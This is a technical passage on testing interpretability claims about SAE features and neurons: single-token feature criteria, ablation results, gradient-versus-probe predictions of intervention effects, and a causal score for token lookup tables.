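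This technique is useful when a label requires judgement. To test "fires in discussions of court procedure", for example, someone has to decide which passages discuss court procedure, and a random sample would contain very few. Token counts don't need the technique, because a computer can quickly check every occurrence of " court". The CVPR paper measured how much work the technique saves on images, so the amount may be different for text.

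### Removing features tied to a single token

A label can predict activation perfectly even if the neuron has no effect on the output. To test for an effect, researchers change the activation and measure how the output changes. Cho and colleagues did this for SAE features tied to a single word, across 208 combinations of model, layer and SAE.

Cho and colleagues first identify such features from the 20 tokens that activate each one most. At least 60% of these tokens must be the same word or its variants, the top token must be a whole word, and the gap between the two highest activations must be at least 0.3 of the highest. They call these criteria conservative, but the gap threshold is lenient because it is well below 0.77, the value that only 1% of random lists exceed.

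We can estimate how lenient it is. If every way of dividing the activation among 20 tokens is equally likely, the chance of a gap of at least 0.3 is

∏ j / (j + 3/7), multiplying over j from 2 to 20,

which is about 35%. The 99th percentile in this simple model is 0.68, lower than the paper's 0.77, so the paper's random lists have larger gaps and probably pass even more often. The other criteria do most of the filtering. In GPT-2 Small, 4,227 features passed the gap and word-variant thresholds, but only 364 remained after the whole-word requirement.

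The removal experiments used a different detector, which needs no activation data. It compares each feature's output direction with the model's embedding of every token and selects features that match one token much better than any other. The experiments therefore don't directly test features selected from their top activating tokens, and the lenient gap threshold doesn't weaken the causal results.

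For each selected feature, Cho and colleagues ran the model on 4,096 passages and subtracted the feature's contribution wherever it was active. They measured the change in the logit of the feature's token and compared it with the effect of removing random features with similar activation. Removing the selected features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the random ones in 178 of the 208 layer conditions, after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

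The effects were consistent but mostly small. The 208 conditions came from seven combinations of model and SAE. In six of the combinations, the median drop in the logit was between 0.002 and 0.027, which lowers the odds of the token by less than 3%. In the seventh, which used Llama 3.1 8B, the median drop was 0.37, which lowers the odds by about 31%.

Some of the effect may come from how the detector selects features, because removing a direction that resembles a token's embedding could lower that token's logit whatever the feature does. To check this, Cho and colleagues compared the selected features with the unselected features that best matched the same tokens. The selected features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine tests. But in layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, the average drop was 1.91 for the selected features and 1.32 for the comparison features, so the match with the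 embedding may explain much of the effect there.

The experiment also measured only the effect on the logit of the token the feature fires on. For a feature that fires on " court", that logit is the model's score for " court" as the *next* token, and " court" rarely follows itself. Lowering that score therefore doesn't show that the feature helps the model predict what usually comes next. A neuron that promotes " ruled" after " court" could matter more to the output and show no effect in this test.

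### Association scores and intervention effects

In an October 2026 paper, Guo and colleagues show that scores based on the association between SAE features and a model's answers do not, in general, determine the effect of changing those features. They did not study token lists.

A simple case from their paper shows why. Two features always have the same activation in ordinary text, but only the second affects the output. Both are equally associated with the output, so a regression on the first would wrongly predict that changing it alone changes the output. More ordinary text wouldn't help, because the two features never vary separately there.

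To predict an intervention's effect, Guo and colleagues used the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a very small change in each activation. The predicted average effect is

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)],

where H is the set of activations, Δ(H) is the change the researcher makes to them, F is the output, ∇F is its gradient and E is the average over prompts. They compared this with a linear probe, a regression that predicts the output from a feature's activation at the final token of the prompt. They then removed features one at a time and checked whether each method had correctly predicted an increase or a decrease.

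| Model | Gradient: correct sign | Probe: correct sign |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

These percentages include only removals that changed the output. The probe's results look worse than chance partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The probe predicts zero for any feature that never fires at the final token, even if it affects the output from an earlier position. The results therefore don't mean that associations usually point in the wrong direction.

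Gradients predicted the effects of small changes well, but when the researchers pushed features to five times their maximum observed activation, most predictions were off by more than half. Gradients are a quick way to find promising neurons, but intervening on those neurons is a better test.

Enrichment ratios can't determine a neuron's effects either, because they depend only on the tokens and the neuron's activations. Changing every weight between the neuron's output and the prediction could make the model generate completely different text, but the enrichment table for the same input would be identical.

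### Testing a token list by intervention

Bills and colleagues proposed a score that measures how well an explanation captures the part of a neuron's activity that affects the output. It works equally well with a token lookup table. The researcher replaces the neuron's activations on new text with the table's predictions and calculates

score = 1 − D(table) / D(mean).

D(table) is the average change in the model's next-token probabilities when the table's predictions replace the real activations. D(mean) is the change when the neuron's overall average replaces them everywhere. A score of 1 means the table preserves the neuron's effect completely, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the overall average. Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation because this score takes a lot of compute to calculate, but the amount should be manageable for a single neuron with a published token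 list.

D(mean) is worth reporting as well. If it is close to zero, the neuron's variation hardly affects the model's predictions on that text, and the score means little.

To test " court", a researcher can set the neuron's activation to zero where it fires on that token in new documents, then do the same where it fires equally strongly on other tokens in legal documents. If the two changes affect the model's predictions by a similar amount and in a similar way, the neuron's effect probably isn't specific to " court", even though the token is enriched.
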